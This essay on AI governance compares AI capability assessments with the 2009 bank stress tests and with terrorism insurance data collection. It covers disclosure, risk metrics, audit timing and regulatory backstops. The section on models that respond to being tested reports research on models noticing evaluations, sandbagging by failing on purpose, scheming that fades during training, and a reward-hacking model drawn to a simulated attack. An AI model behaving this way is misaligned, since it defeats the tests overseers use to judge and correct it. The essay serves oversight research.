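Anthropic and OpenAI faced this problem in the autumn of 2026. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when (Anthropic, 2026). They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect newer "post-quantum" methods, designed to withstand quantum computers. The National Security Agency had urged organisations on 2 December to switch to those methods at once.

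*OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies will not publish how they found the weaknesses. They have also restricted access to the research (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*). The New York Times reported that the agency had asked them to pause such work, but they did not announce a pause. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because other laboratories could make the same discoveries.

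*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week in which partial disclosure and conflicting warnings unsettled markets, before the government and the companies coordinated their message. People knew that something was wrong but could not judge how bad it was, much like bank investors in early 2009. Officials could have said in the first announcement how serious the weaknesses were, which systems they affected and when more information would follow, without publishing an attack. This might have avoided some of the alarm.

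The same division would work for most capability assessments. An assessor could publish each developer's completed form, including the success rates, and withhold the tasks, the logs of successful attacks and any unrepaired flaws. Criminals might learn from the published scores which released model is best at hacking, but they can find that out by trying the models themselves.

Charnock and colleagues would give developers a narrow right to remove sensitive facts from a public report, but not merely embarrassing ones. The assessor would have to state whether a removal affected the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full version to the company's board and sometimes to regulators. These rules are stricter than those in METR's pilot. By contrast, the regulator in Americans for Responsible Innovation's story never tells the public that the developer's model had crossed a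 danger threshold. Keeping such findings private might make companies more cooperative, but customers and investors could not tell a careful developer from a careless one.

### No capital ratio for AI risk

Mortgage losses, trading losses, revenue and capital were all measured in dollars, so the supervisors could add up a bank's losses, subtract its revenue and compare the result with its capital. AI capability assessments have no common unit, so an assessor cannot add a 50 percent score on hacking tasks to a 20 percent score on biology tasks, or compare the total with a developer's safeguards.

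Mehta tries to build such a measure. He multiplies three numbers to estimate how much damage a model could do if it misbehaved:

compute at risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Scores for autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely used system in the industry so far. A second measure counts the hours experts have spent attacking the model, and gives more weight to independent testers and to those with deeper access. With Mehta's illustrative weights, 500 hours through a public interface count as 100, while 120 hours with full access to the model's internals count as 120. A third score measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. Models that do badly on these measures would need tighter restrictions and more outside audits.

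Weighting the testing hours is sensible because it stops a developer from claiming credit for thousands of hours of shallow tests. The damage formula has a more serious problem, because it measures a model's autonomy relative to the most autonomous system yet released. A model with a training compute of 100 units, an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of 0.5 scores 40. If a rival then releases a system twice as autonomous as any before it, the first model's autonomy falls to 0.4 and its score to 20, although it is no less dangerous. Mehta prefers a scale that moves with the industry, but a bank's capital requirement does not halve because another bank has taken bigger risks.

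Mehta acknowledges that the comparison has limits. AI has no equivalent of the accounts against which auditors can check a bank's capital, and no market continually reprices an AI developer's risk as investors reprice a bank's. He also accepts that ratios and buffers might give a false impression of rigour, and says trials should show whether his measures work before anyone relies on them. Until trials have shown this, an assessor would do better to publish separate results for each danger than to combine them into one number.

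The lack of data is as much of a problem as the lack of a unit. When the supervisors set a loss rate of 18 to 20 percent for credit cards, they could compare it with many years of defaults. AI developers have a few years of incidents, which they record in different ways and often keep private.

### Results that go out of date

The supervisors used the banks' balance sheets from 31 December 2008 and published results in May 2009, when the banks still held most of the same loans. An AI assessor who took four months might be reporting on a model that the developer had already replaced.

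Even bank tests can be too slow for a company that changes quickly. Silicon Valley Bank's assets passed $100 billion in 2020 and had roughly doubled a year later. It failed in March 2023, before the Federal Reserve had included it in an annual stress test.

Brundage and colleagues propose that every finding should list the conditions it depends on and lapse when those conditions no longer hold. For example, a finding that a model cannot take over a company network might lapse when the developer gives it new tools or a larger computing budget. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters such as management at intervals, check fast-changing ones automatically, and return after a major release or a serious incident. This schedule is more realistic than an annual test, but readers would have to compare findings from different dates. An assessor could also test every developer's best model within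 the same two weeks once or twice a year, which would recreate the common starting date used in the 2009 stress tests.

### Models that respond to being tested

An AI model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, whereas a borrower does not become more likely to repay because a supervisor is looking at the loan. Charnock and colleagues cite research on OpenAI's o3, released in 2025. During one stage of its training, the share of cases in which its written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2 percent to more than 20 percent. Other researchers have shown that models can hide dangerous abilities by deliberately doing badly on tests.

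A reassuringly low score therefore needs more evidence behind it than an alarmingly high one, the same burden of proof that supervisors placed on optimistic banks in 2009. A model that breaks into a network has the ability to do so, but one that fails may lack the ability, may have been used badly by the testers, or may have held back. If Birch's model scored 50 after deliberately failing one in five of the tasks it could solve, it could actually solve about 62.

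Assessors with access inside a company can look for that evidence by comparing test results with logs of the model's ordinary work, or by disguising a test as ordinary work. They can also examine versions saved during training. Charnock and colleagues cite a warning from Apollo Research, another testing group, that signs of scheming may appear partway through training and later no longer be visible, so a test of the finished model would miss them.

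Even so, the checks may fail. In one experiment, Anthropic trained a model to seek rewards by cheating. Its standard automated tests did not detect severe misalignment, but the model was strongly inclined to take part in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

### What would serve as the backstop

If Judge is right that regulators avoid revealing problems they cannot contain, an AI assessor with no agreed response to a dangerous result will be under pressure not to find one. The response would have to be ready before the test, as the backstop of public money was in 2009.

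Delayed or restricted release is the simplest candidate. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public after its own tests showed that the model could find software flaws faster than any existing tool, and offered it to a small group of vetted companies for defensive work. Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* recounts that on 7 April 2026 the Treasury secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve briefed the heads of five large banks on the model. The delay gave defenders a head start. But Anthropic could have decided otherwise, competitors may soon build something similar, and a delayed release does nothing about a model already running inside the company.

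Added safeguards are closer to the capital plans of 2009. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's story, government testers get more hacking ability out of a model than the developer's staff did, enough to cross a threshold in the developer's published safety policy. The company has seven days to submit a plan, and it stops using the model internally until it has carried out the plan. That gives the company a clear route back to normal, as the six-month deadline did for the banks. But nobody can say in advance how many attacks a new safeguard will stop, whereas a dollar of new equity absorbs a dollar of losses.

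A government could also hold stronger powers in reserve. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* cites Wills's suggestion that supervisors should be able to "prohibit, delay, order modifications to, or undo" the deployment of a model. Wills's *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* examines why governments give supervisors so much discretion and how they often use it well. Discretion is useful when nobody can predict the form of the next danger. But a company that expects severe and unpredictable penalties has more reason to hide bad results, so routine problems need a milder, published procedure. Americans for Responsible Innovation would likewise keep emergency orders for imminent and severe harm that existing standards did not foresee.

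The encryption case suggests another kind of backstop, a remedy that exists before the bad news is announced. American officials had approved the first post-quantum standards in 2024, so in December 2026 the government could tell organisations what to do without explaining the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI planned to move their systems by the middle of 2027, years earlier than they had previously planned. Without a replacement to switch to, the same announcement would have caused more fear and done less good. Governments could prepare similarly for other dangers, for instance by paying hospitals to replace vulnerable software or by stockpiling protective equipment against a biological attack.

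None of these would do everything the Treasury's money did. Mehta points out that if banks' buffers fail, a central bank can still lend to the whole system, but nobody has an equivalent tool for a harmful AI system that has already spread. More therefore has to be done before a model is used, including inside the company that built it.

### Collecting data without a verdict: terrorism insurance

The US government already collects data about terrorism, another danger with few past cases and a deliberate attacker. Many insurers stopped covering terrorism after the attacks of September 2001, so in 2002 Congress created a program that requires commercial insurers to offer the cover and has the government pay part of the losses from a very large attack. An insurer first bears losses equal to 20 percent of its annual premiums in the covered lines, and the government then pays 80 percent of the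 rest. An insurer with $1 billion of such premiums and $700 million of losses would bear the first $200 million, and the government would pay $400 million of the remaining $500 million.

A 2015 law requires the Treasury to collect data from these insurers every year. They report on standard forms how much terrorism cover they sell, where the insured property is, what they charge and how much of the risk they pass on to other insurers. The smallest insurers are exempt. The Treasury has also asked insurers to estimate their losses from a specified hypothetical attack, so part of the exercise resembles a stress test. The Treasury publishes industry totals and does not pass or fail any insurer.

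Given what is known today, a similar data call for AI would in some ways work better than a full copy of the 2009 exercise. Developers could report facts that don't depend on a theory of how a catastrophe would happen, such as how many AI agents they run internally, what those agents can access, how much of the agents' work a person reviews, and how often the agents violate their instructions. The fictional developer in Americans for Responsible Innovation's story files figures like these each quarter, and the resident examiners submit their own estimates, so a false report would probably stand out. After several years, assessors would have some of the kinds of records that bank supervisors already had in 2009.

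Insurers have a strong reason to cooperate because they get federal protection. AI developers would have no comparable reason unless Congress offered them a similar benefit or made the reports compulsory. A year is also a long time between reports on AI. If the government published only industry totals, outsiders could see whether human review was declining across the industry but not which developer had cut it the most.
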